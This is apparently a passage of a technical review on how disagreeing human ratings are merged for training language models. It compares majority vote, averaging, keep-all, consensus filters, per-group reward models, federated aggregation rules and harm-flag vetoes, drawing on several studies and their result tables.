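Ali and colleagues' data cover 1,761 prompt-reply pairs, with about three raters for each. The prompts all concerned gender, and many were hostile. An "uncensored" model (one without the usual safety training) wrote the replies. To get a range of attitudes, the researchers sometimes told it to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy.

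In the US and Germany, 1,095 people each rated five replies. They used a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to judge whether each reply was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped and helpful. On average across these qualities, raters gave differing scores to 85.3% of the replies.

The researchers then turned the 5,475 toxicity ratings into five training sets:

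- Keep-all used every rating.
- Averaging took the mean rating and rounded it to the nearest point on the scale.
- Majority vote took the most common rating and broke ties at random.
- The random-rater rule used one person's rating and ignored the others.
- Full consensus, a strict consensus filter, kept only replies that everyone had rated the same.

The researchers used DPO to train seven uncensored open models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on each set, treating the less toxic reply as the preferred one. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' replies for toxicity from 0 to 1. Two human experts checked its scores on 50 replies and agreed with it about 85% of the time.

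| Rule | Ratings left for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-all | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Averaging | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Random rater | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | About 260 | −0.039 |

The changes are measured against the same models before this training and pooled across all seven. The numbers of ratings follow from the rules, though the last is an estimate based on the overall rate of disagreement. Keep-all reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote and about six times as much as full consensus, but was not clearly better than averaging. Ali and colleagues conclude that majority vote and consensus filters discard useful information in the disagreement.

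### Data, noise or minority opinion

The consensus result is hard to interpret because the rule left very little data, which alone may explain why it did badly. DPO also needs two replies to the same prompt, so if each reply has a 15% chance of passing the filter, both pass only about 2% of the time. Ali and colleagues gave each group the same number of ratings when they compared groups of raters, but they report no such control for the merging rules.

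The amount of data doesn't fully explain the results, though. Keep-all had three times as many ratings as averaging but did only slightly better. Averaging, majority vote and the random rater all left one rating per reply, yet averaging reduced toxicity 45% more than majority vote did.

This may be partly because majority vote works poorly on a five-point scale with so few raters. If three people rate a reply 2, 4 and 5 for toxicity, no score has a majority, so the rule picks one at random. The same happens whenever a reply has two raters and they disagree. Many labels in the majority-vote set must therefore have been one person's rating, which would explain why the result is so close to the random rater's. Averaging uses everyone's rating, and if three raters make independent errors, the typical error in their mean is 58% as large as in a single rating. This experiment is therefore a weak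 test of majority voting on comparisons, where raters choose between two replies and a majority usually exists.

The random-rater rule is the closest of the five to normal practice. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of how reward models can learn the strength of preferences, draws one of MultiPref's four ratings at random for each comparison to simulate typical RLHF data. Compared with the random-rater rule, taking a majority vote of about three ratings per reply improved the result by only 0.012, while averaging the same ratings improved it by 0.083.

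Ali and colleagues explain their results by saying that majority vote suppresses minority views. Suppose three raters score a reply 2, 2 and 5. Majority vote produces a label of 2, which discards the score from the rater who saw serious toxicity. Averaging produces a 3, and keep-all leaves the 5 in the training data along with both 2s. The two most effective rules may have worked because they took such objections into account. The results fit this explanation and the one about noise equally well. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to give every rule the same number of training pairs and check whether the gains came from replies to which only a minority objected.

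If minority objections do explain the gains, a rule that responds when one rater in three objects could make a model's character less distinctive, because it will push the model towards replies that nobody objects to. The definition of toxicity that raters saw included rudeness and disrespect, so training against it might also make a model less blunt. Ali and colleagues compared the merging rules on toxicity alone and did not measure humour, warmth or directness, so their results don't show whether the less toxic models lost any of these traits.

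The trained models also answered 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the rules had no consistent effect on their scores. Full consensus lowered the largest model's score (Qwen3-14B) by 5.5 percentage points but raised the smallest model's score by 1.3.

### Who rated, and on what scale

Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on ratings from different groups, using keep-all each time. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. GPT-4o-mini scored emotional awareness as present or absent. On this measure, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters' ratings.

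The training results for emotional awareness are the reverse of what the ratings would suggest. For the same reply, the odds of a higher emotional-awareness rating were 27% greater among conservatives than among liberals, and 44% greater among Black participants than among White ones. This may be because training has less contrast to learn from when people rate most replies highly. A group's high ratings for a quality therefore don't guarantee that training on those ratings will produce more of it.

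How the researchers merged the ratings mattered more than who gave them. The difference between averaging and majority vote was 0.071, twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. Much of the disagreement was also within groups. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was only 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity among raters in the same group.

To test the effect of the scale, the researchers converted the five-point ratings to three points (disagree, neutral, agree) and to two, dropping the neutral ratings. With keep-all, toxicity fell by 0.242 on the five-point scale, 0.225 on the three-point scale and 0.198 on the two-point scale. The two-point version also had less data, so the loss of information about strength of opinion may explain only part of the difference. Two-point ratings with keep-all still did better than five-point ratings with majority vote, so in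 this experiment discarding strength of opinion did less harm than discarding all but one label per reply.

Training on one quality also changed another. Models trained only to be less toxic gained 0.068 in emotional awareness, not significantly less than the 0.083 gained by models trained on emotional awareness itself. The models trained on emotional awareness also became about 0.146 less toxic, as much as models trained on toxicity with the random-rater rule. This resembles the trait hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues describe. A merging rule applied only to harm ratings could therefore affect warmth too, although this experiment can't show which rule would increase warmth most.

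All these comparisons used DPO. Ali and colleagues also tested GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own replies with one another. When they trained on both qualities at once, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO reduced it by 0.020. The five merging rules might have differed much less with GRPO, or ranked in another order.

### Reward models don't notice the split

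Zhang and colleagues looked at an earlier stage of training. For both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, they trained one Bradley-Terry reward model on majority labels and another on every individual rating, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct each time. They tested the reward models on comparisons not in the training data.

The table gives the average probability that each reward model assigned to the reply it scored higher. A value of 0.5 would mean that the model scored the replies equally.

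| Raters' opinions | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, keep-all | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, keep-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Mostly ties | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

After training on MultiPref's majority labels, the reward model was about as confident on pairs that divided raters as on pairs with a clear winner, meaning that no rater preferred the other reply. It was most confident where raters significantly preferred opposite replies. On HelpSteer2 it was less confident about divided pairs, by 0.03. Each row contains 69 to 298 pairs, so small differences mean little.

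Keep-all lowered the reward models' confidence on every kind of pair, but it did not separate pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on. In theory, a closer split should produce a smaller reward gap, but a reward model has to predict from the text alone which new pairs will divide people. These models seem to have learned that raters often disagree, but not which pairs they disagree on.

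The lower confidence may also make little difference to the finished model. A probability of 0.798 corresponds to a reward gap of 1.37, and 0.663 to a gap of 0.68. If two replies start out equally likely and the penalty β is 0.1, reinforcement learning raises the favoured reply to more than 99.8% of the output with either gap. If β is 1, the favoured reply makes up 80% of the output with the larger gap and 66% with the smaller. Keep-all would therefore preserve noticeably more of the less popular style only when the penalty is strong.

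### Predicting a spread of opinion

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a mean and a variance for each reply. The means and variances of two replies determine how the difference in their rewards should vary from rater to rater. The researchers counted a difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusted the means and variances so that the predicted share of raters giving each answer matched the raters' actual answers. If two replies have similar means and large variances, people will probably disagree about them.

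For HelpSteer2, the researchers trained another reward model to predict how likely a rater was to give each score from 1 to 5. A reply counts as divisive if the model predicts many 1s and 5s.

The table shows how often each reward model agreed with individual raters and how well it detected pairs with diverging preferences. The detection score is the chance that the model ranks a random pair with diverging preferences as more divisive than a random pair that raters agreed on, so guessing would score 0.5.

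| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Single score, keep-all | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

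The models that predict a single score did slightly worse than guessing. Those that predict a distribution did better and, with the new method, lost no accuracy. But the improvement is modest, since a detection score of 0.615 still means ranking the two pairs wrongly nearly four times in ten. The training method also matters. The earlier method, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, ignores ties and preference strength, and was barely more accurate than chance on MultiPref.

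Zhang and colleagues did not train a chatbot with these reward models. They suggest that developers could use the models to find divisive pairs, then either remove those pairs from training, which would amount to a consensus filter, or treat them specially.

A simpler way to use disagreement is to change how large a reward gap the training asks for. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep one winner per comparison but add a margin m to the usual formula, so that training minimises

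−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), with m = |k − n/2| / (n/2)

where k of n votes favour one particular reply. A unanimous vote gives a margin of 1 and an even split gives 0. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when the vote was one-sided.

Real votes would have been too expensive, so the researchers had a language model, Llama 3 70B, judge each comparison ten times. They tested the resulting reward model on 150 comparisons for which three people had estimated how many of ten users would prefer each reply. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626 for prompts with several acceptable answers and stayed at about 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer. The largest gain was on PRISM, from 0.472 to 0.658, but that figure is based on only 25 comparisons.

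Ten judgments from one language model are also a doubtful substitute for judgments from ten people, because they show how uncertain the model is, which may have little to do with how much people's tastes differ. Fettach and colleagues found that language models agreed with one another about jokes more than they agreed with people, so the method could give a large margin to a joke that would divide a human audience.

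A developer can use real vote counts directly where they exist, as on Reddit. *VPO* (2024) proposes a Bayesian estimate, based on the number of votes as well as the split, of the probability that people prefer one reply to another. For example, an estimate that starts with one imaginary vote for each side gives 75% for a 2–0 result and 99.5% for a 200–0 result, although the raw split is 100% in both cases.

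### Stricter and softer votes

*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) shows more clearly what happens when the amount of data changes along with the rule, though its voters are not people. It studies models that give different answers in different languages. For example, when a user whose stated nationality is British asks about literature, a model might mention Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish.

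The C-3PO method gives a model the same multiple-choice question in eight languages and treats the eight answers as votes. An answer wins if it gets at least two votes and more than any other answer. DPO then trains the model to give the winning answer in every language.

The researchers compared this plurality rule with several alternatives. A strict majority requires five of the eight languages to agree. A soft vote adds up the probabilities that the model gives each option in each language, so confident answers count for more. The full version of the soft vote also gives less weight to languages in which the model has low confidence, uses each language's second choice as the rejected answer, and drops questions where the top two options are close.

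The table shows how each alternative changed the number of training pairs and the consistency of answers across languages, compared with plurality. Consistency is measured with a form of kappa, and plurality scored 0.387 for Qwen, 0.505 for Llama and 0.669 for Gemma.

| Rule | Qwen-2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict majority | 36% fewer pairs, +0.004 | 25% fewer, 0.000 | 12% fewer, −0.081 |
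| Soft vote | 16% more, +0.002 | 13% more, −0.006 | 11% more, −0.039 |
| Full soft version | 16% fewer, −0.001 | 12% fewer, +0.012 | 6% fewer, −0.022 |

No alternative significantly improved consistency on any model. The changes in consistency don't follow the number of training pairs. Strict majority removed the most data for Qwen without reducing consistency, and it caused the largest drop for Gemma, where it removed the least. Losing a third of the data therefore doesn't always reduce consistency, although the consensus filter in Ali and colleagues' experiment removed far more.

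The rules differed more in their side effects. The researchers told each model that it was a person from a particular country and checked how often its answers matched that country's. Plurality training lowered Llama's match rate from 49.9% to 43.1%, and its accuracy on a test of cultural knowledge from 69.8% to 62.0% for countries in the training data. Training with the full soft version avoided most of both drops, with scores of 48.2% and 67.9%. It used only 6% fewer pairs than the original C-3PO training, and there was no significant change in consistency.

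This hints at an effect on character, since playing a role and having a distinctive manner both require a model to depart from its most common answer. But Qwen's score rose slightly after plurality training, and Gemma's fell by only 2.5 points. The full soft version also changes several things at once, so Resck and colleagues do not credit the recovery to any one of them.

In their data, voting also amplified the most common answers, which were those associated with the US. Qwen originally chose these answers 10.2% of the time, but they made up 14.3% of the winning answers in its training data. After training, Qwen chose them 11.3% of the time, so little of the amplification reached the model.

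### Giving some raters more weight

Developers can also give some raters more influence than others. *RE-PO* (2025) tests a method that estimates each rater's reliability while the language model trains. The paper compares it with ordinary DPO on MultiPref, whose training data comes from 227 people, using AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's replies with those of a reference model. Switching from DPO to RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B.

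Even with these gains, the model could get worse for people with minority tastes. A rater who consistently prefers short, dry replies will often disagree with the others, and so will a careless one. A method that infers reliability from agreement may give both less weight. A higher win rate doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't show whose preferences the model now satisfies.

### AI judges also pick a side

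Several of these experiments used AI judges to measure the result, and these judges have their own preferences. Zhang and colleagues gave one the standard instructions from Chatbot Arena's automated benchmark and allowed ties. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1% of the pairs where they clearly preferred one response. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. A model that serves a minority preference can therefore lose points even when people disagree about which response is better.

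The judge also tended to prefer compliance to refusal when people disagreed about two replies to a harmful prompt. In these MultiPref pairs, a reply that complied beat a refusal 68% of the time and lost 18% of the time. When both replies were refusals, the judge usually favoured one that suggested professional help (77% wins, 12% losses) or criticised the user's request or values (65% wins, 25% losses). Refusals that plainly stated that the model could not comply lost 71% of the time. The replies may have differed in other ways, such as length. But if developers use this kind of score to choose between merging rules, they may select for advice and moralising over brief refusals.

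The pattern is similar for ambiguous requests. Some models ask what the user means, and others answer several possible readings at once. An AI judge scoring single replies out of 10 gave the longer answers that covered several readings an average of 8.48, and clarifying questions an average of 6.94.

Zhang and colleagues then used their reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. On 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. On six ambiguous prompts, one of the models asked for clarification, and it lost on five of them.

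A merging rule could change which style of reply wins without changing the overall ranking of a small set of models. In *Whose Gold?*, experts and crowdworkers disagreed about many individual comparisons in MultiPref but ranked its six models in the same order. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would change the order with a probability of 0.86.

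## Experiments with group rewards and distributional targets

Ali and colleagues merged the ratings without regard to which raters tended to agree. A developer can instead keep groups of raters separate, or record how widely opinions vary, and use that information when training the language model. Most experiments with these methods use simulated raters or opinion surveys, where the groups are more clearly defined than those a company is likely to find among its users.

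### One reward model per group

Much of the later work refers back to *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which learns the groups and the rewards together. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with that many reward models. The method assigns each rater to the group whose reward model best predicts that rater's past choices, then trains each reward model only on its own group's ratings. It repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The procedure requires a record of which ratings came from the same person, but not of that person's age or country.

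The language model then trains in rounds. In each round, the trainer estimates the average reward each group would give the model's current replies, finds the group with the lowest average, and updates the model to raise that average. The next round may favour a different group. The usual penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

The first test used GPT-2, a small early model, to continue film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the simulated raters preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. With a single reward model, GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. With MaxMin-RLHF, the reviews were both positive and short. This was an easy case, because a review can be both and neither group cared much about the quality the other wanted. The result is still informative because the single reward model neglected brevity even though nobody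 objected to it.

### Minority styles under a single reward

In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated all the raters. Each rater followed one instruction, such as choosing the reply a primary school pupil could easily understand, or the one only a PhD student in the field could. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on different mixtures of these two groups and checked how often it predicted each group's choices.

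| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority (simple) | Accuracy for minority (expert) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the drop in the reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices had already occurred when the minority made up a third of raters. At that point, the model predicted those choices slightly worse than a coin toss would. Shrinking the minority to one rater in eleven lowered accuracy by only another 7 points.

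The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for this pair of groups and two others. GPT-4 compared the trained and original models' replies to 50 prompts, judging them by each group's instruction. The table gives the trained model's win rate for the majority and then for the minority.

| Majority / minority taste | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
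|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / expert | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Concise / informative | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Friendly and funny / unfriendly | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

A win rate below 50% means that training made the model worse for that group. At 10:1, the minority's win rate was below 50% in all three pairs. With only 50 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, so no single figure is strong evidence, but the minority's win rate fell by 7 or 8 points in each pair when the ratio moved from 1:1 to 10:1.

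The advantage of MaxMin-RLHF is less clear. By the researchers' description, its reward models learned from equally large groups, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 column, where it leads by 1 to 8 points. Part of its larger lead over the 10:1 column may come from balanced data. The last row is also puzzling, because a reply can hardly be both friendlier and less friendly than the original, yet the model won on both counts. The model may have changed its manner from prompt to prompt, or GPT-4's ratings may have reflected general quality as well as style. The majority preferred humour in this test, so the results don't show what happens to jokes that only a few people enjoy.

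If balance matters this much, deciding whom to ask is also a kind of aggregation rule. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes spending a limited budget of human feedback on particular types of user and comparisons, according to an explicit welfare priority. *MPO* (2025), which presents a less computationally demanding way to combine preferences after training, describes MaxMin-RLHF as unstable because it balances competing objectives, and computationally demanding because it needs several reward models and reinforcement learning.

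*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller simulation that deals directly with length and formality. Its 60 simulated raters were programmed to prefer replies that were concise (20 to 35 words), detailed (60 to 90 words), or technical and formal. A single reward model predicted 46.9% of their choices, which is worse than guessing overall and makes it a weak baseline. Separate models for three inferred groups predicted 67.9%. Both kinds were simple statistical models fitted to 971 comparisons, and the researchers did not use them to train a language model.

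### Countries as groups

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) held the groups fixed and varied the rule for combining their rewards. In federated training, each group keeps its data private. A central server sends the model's answers to every group, the groups score them, and the server combines the scores into one reward.

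The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, which provided 2,554 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology. One question was whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union. The model, Gemma-2-2B-it, either estimated what share of a typical group would choose each option or ranked the options by popularity. The prompt didn't name a country, so the model had to give a single answer for all of them.

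The server used the average of the countries' rewards, the minimum, the maximum, or an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly so far. Under the adaptive rule, a country's weight is proportional to

exp((1 − h) / 0.1)

where h is its past score. A country that has scored 0.1 lower than another therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight. When the countries' scores are nearly equal, the rule reverts to a plain average.

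The minimum rule here is stricter than MaxMin-RLHF and closer to a veto. It takes the lowest reward for each answer, whereas MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's rewards over all prompts and then takes the lowest average. Under the minimum rule, a model can't make up for annoying a group in one reply by pleasing it in the next. In the first coffee-shop example, it would always give the joke, while a model under MaxMin-RLHF would sometimes give the joke and sometimes the blunt reply.

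The table shows results for the ranking task. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for each option in the right position, with the most credit for the top one. (The paper calls it a Borda reward, but it is not the Borda count.)

| Rule | Average country | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
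| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The minimum rule lowered average quality without helping the worst-served country. Srewa and colleagues repeated the ranking test with two other training rewards, and the minimum rule had the lowest average both times. One possible reason is that it takes its signal for each question from a single country, often one with unusual answers to that question, so the model is trained inconsistently from one question to the next. The researchers recommend the adaptive rule, which had the best average, but in their results plain averaging served the worst-served country best.

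The rules differed much less when the model estimated shares. In one version of that task, the reward measured the distance between the model's estimate and each country's answers. The average distance was 0.05 under the average, minimum and adaptive rules. The maximum rule reduced it to 0.03 but left the worst-served country slightly further away, at 0.07 instead of 0.06. An estimate of shares can be a compromise between countries, but a ranking has to put one option first. Including a joke in a reply is more like a ranking, because the reply either contains one or doesn't.

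### A second round with more models

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), by the same researchers, refines the adaptive rule. The new rule smooths each group's past score, so that one bad round doesn't change the group's weight much, and reverts to averaging only when the groups' rewards are almost identical. The researchers tested it on the Pew surveys and on OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions, where they defined groups by traits such as religion, income, education and political party. They also added two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B.

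For the ranking task, each cell gives the score of the average group and then of the worst-served group.

| Survey and model | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, Gemma | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Pew, Llama | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Pew, Qwen | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| OpinionQA, Gemma | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
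| OpinionQA, Llama | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| OpinionQA, Qwen | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

This time the minimum rule did better than averaging for the worst-served group in all six settings, though sometimes by very little. It lowered the average score in three settings, by as much as 0.075, and raised it by about 0.005 in the other three. Both Llama results show a clear drop in the average and neither Qwen result does, so how much the average falls when the worst-served group is protected seems to depend on the model as well as the rule.

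APPA had the best average score in five settings and the best worst-group score in four. The paper's headline figure, a 28% improvement for the worst-served group, comes from the first row, where Gemma's score rose from 0.359 under averaging to 0.461 under APPA. But Gemma had scored 0.434 for its worst-served country before training. An earlier training step, which used only the most common answer to each question, had lowered that score to 0.329, and averaging recovered little of the loss. The earlier step raised the scores of Llama and Qwen.

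When the models estimated shares, the minimum and average rules were again close in most settings. Qwen was the exception on both the Pew data and OpinionQA. On the Pew data, the minimum rule led 0.786 to 0.706 for the worst-served country. On OpinionQA, it beat APPA on average score, 0.823 to 0.780.

All the federated results rely partly on estimated opinions, because each country answered only some of the questions. A separate model called PluralLLM filled in the missing answers, and the experiments used its estimates both to train the models and to score them. If PluralLLM misjudged a country, a model could earn a high score by repeating the mistake.

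### Predicting a spread of opinion and choosing how to read it

After proving the Borda result, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning. This method trains a reward model on ordinary comparisons to predict a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score. It doesn't require raters to be identified or divided into groups.

In the simpler version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which together describe a bell curve of opinion. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A to B is the chance that a random draw from A's curve is higher than a random draw from B's:

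P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If A's mean is higher by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, A should win 92% of the time. If both are 2, A should win only 64% of the time. Training adjusts the means and deviations to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. A divisive reply is recognisable because it sometimes loses to poor replies and sometimes beats excellent ones.

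The other version divides the scale into evenly spaced scores and predicts a probability for each. Unlike a bell curve, it can represent two separate camps of annotators.

The researchers first tried the method on artificial options with values between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, all raters agreed on an option's value. Above 0.8, half the raters valued the option at twice the normal amount and half valued it at nothing. The method correctly predicted a wide spread only for the divisive options.

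The trainer must then turn each predicted spread back into a single reward, and the method chosen acts as an aggregation rule. Suppose a reward model has learned the exact spreads in the second coffee-shop example, where six raters score the blunt reply 4, the hedge 3 and the joke 1, while the other four score them 1, 3 and 5.

| Reading of the spread | Blunt reply | Joke | Hedge | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
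| Mean | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 | Hedge |
| 1st percentile | 1 | 1 | 3 | Hedge |
| Median | 4 | 1 | 3 | Blunt reply |
| 70th percentile | 4 | 5 | 3 | Joke |

Using the mean works like averaging. Using a very low percentile counts almost only the harshest raters' opinions, which moves the rule towards a veto. Using a high percentile rewards replies that some people love, however many others dislike them. The bell-curve version gives fewer distinct options, because a bell curve's median is the same as its mean.

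In their main experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues used the same mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels as in their test of ordinary reward models. They measured how much of the predicted variation in scores came from differences between replies rather than differences of opinion about the same reply. In the bell-curve version, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict between the two without any label for it.

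On prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, using the mean score protected no better than an ordinary reward model. Using the 1st percentile reduced how often the reward models preferred the harmful answer, by about a third in the bell-curve version and by more than half in the other. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell by 2 percentage points in the bell-curve version and did not change in the other.

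This tradeoff looks good for safety, but a wide spread of ratings doesn't show why people disagree. A reward model that uses the 1st percentile would penalize a divisive joke in the same way as a dangerous instruction. The 1st percentile is also largely a guess when each reply has only a few ratings, because it depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. The experiment did not measure style, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with these rewards. The bell-curve version's poor accuracy on MultiPref suggests that the method may detect a conflict between two explicit standards better than differences in taste.

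### Sets of reward models without named groups

Halpern and colleagues tested their pairwise calibrated rewards on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated Reddit summaries, and PersonalLLM, where the ten "raters" are reward models. They started each of their own reward models from Llama-3-8B and trained the first to match the share of raters who preferred each reply. They trained each later model on the remaining errors, then adjusted the weights of the whole set, stopping at eight models.

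Sets of only two to four reward models often matched the raters' split on new prompts better than any single reward model could, and the gains tapered off at around six models. The comparison treats a single reward model as casting all its votes for one reply, so if raters split 3 to 1, a single model is off by at least 25 percentage points, while a set of four can match the split exactly. The advantage of sets is therefore partly due to how the match is measured, but the result still shows that a few reward models can learn real splits of opinion.

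To see whether these reward models would lead to different characters, the researchers generated 100 replies to each of 50 prompts and had every reward model rank them. The rankings differed, though least for the Reddit summaries. The researchers also published the top-ranked replies from five reward models for a few hand-picked prompts. All five ranked a cautious, neutral reply first when the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, though the replies varied in length and emphasis. Several of the top replies to a prompt about the hardest sport to play began by saying that the matter was subjective.

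These replies all came from one model that had not yet been trained on any of the rewards. If that model almost never gives a blunt answer, a reward model that favours bluntness will rarely have one to choose. Training a separate language model on each reward might make the characters differ more, but the experiment did not do this.

### Replies in proportion to their supporters

Kim and colleagues trained a language model. In their film test, the proportional method reduced how much a group could gain by misreporting its preferences. Misreporting raised the probability of the group's favourite film by an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard RLHF, 1.2 points under Nash learning and less than 0.1 points under one intermediate setting of the proportional method.

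They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three sets of preferences. In one, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours. The other two used ordinary prompts and simulated groups that differed in expertise or style, similar to those in MaxMin-RLHF. GPT-4.1 made the choices for these groups and later classified the trained model's replies. The table gives the trained model's win rate against the original, followed by the fraction of its fair share that the worst-served group's favourite received.

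| Preferences | Most proportional setting | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 61.6% / 0.09 | 85.7% / 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76.1% / 0.14 | 77.0% / 0.13 |
| Style | 84.0% / 0.50 | 84.8% / 0.38 |

For style, proportionality lowered the win rate by less than one point. If 40% of people preferred a style, a fraction of 0.50 would mean that the model used it in at least 20% of replies, compared with 15% under DPO. Ordinary DPO therefore kept a good deal of the less popular style in this test, whereas simple calculations with a weak penalty predict that it would almost disappear.

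Colours were much harder. The proportional setting lost 24 points of win rate, and some colours still got only 9% of their fair share. If a tenth of people ranked such a colour first, the model would name it about once in 110 answers. Kim and colleagues call their results initial evidence and note that errors in GPT-4.1's classifications may have made the comparison for expertise and style less clear.

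### Simulated groups, surveys and real conversation

The simulated raters in MaxMin-RLHF each cared about one thing and followed a written instruction, and the method sorted all of them into the right groups after four rounds. Real people are harder to sort because their tastes may not form separate groups, as Higashi found for art, and may depend on context. Someone who likes dry humour may want it in a chat about coffee but not in one about a diagnosis. Even modest inconsistency makes the grouping less accurate. Gopinadh and colleagues' artificial raters followed their group's taste 80% to 85% of the time, and the inferred groups only partly matched the true ones, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

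GPT-4 was both rater and judge. It picked the replies that a person who likes wit would choose, and then judged whether the trained model had become wittier. Success on such a test may mean only that the model has learned GPT-4's idea of wit.

The surveys recorded real people's opinions, but the task was to predict them. A model that correctly estimates that 60% of a country holds a view can still report that estimate in any tone. People who hold a view also may not want an assistant to express it. A survey lists every option in advance, whereas in conversation the model has to write a dry reply before anyone can reward that reply.

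The finding most likely to generalize is that a single reward model serves small groups badly when their preferences conflict with the majority's. This follows from how reward models fit their data, and it appeared for preferences about expertise, level of detail and friendliness. The size of the loss from the minimum rule is unlikely to generalize, since it differed between models on the same survey questions.

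To test character directly, researchers would need real people to each rate many replies that differ mainly in humour or bluntness. The researchers would then train a model under each rule and ask the same people to rate the results. PRISM and Community Alignment already record who gave each rating, so the first part is feasible.

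## Studies of harm flags and refusals

Any rule for merging harm flags can reject a harmless reply that someone flagged by mistake, or accept a harmful one because too few raters noticed the harm.

### The arithmetic of a veto

Suppose each rater wrongly flags a harmless reply 5% of the time, independently of the others. A rule that rejects any reply with at least one flag would then reject 23% of harmless replies with five raters (1 − 0.95⁵) and 64% with twenty. Requiring a majority of five raters to flag a reply would reject only about 0.1%.

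If a reply contains a real harm that only one person in ten can see, such as an insult that only one community would recognise, a majority vote of five random raters will almost always miss it. A rule that lets any one of the five veto the reply will catch it 41% of the time.

| Rule | Harmless replies rejected | Harmful replies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Two flags from five raters | 2% | 8% |
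| One flag from five raters | 23% | 41% |
| One flag from twenty raters | 64% | 88% |
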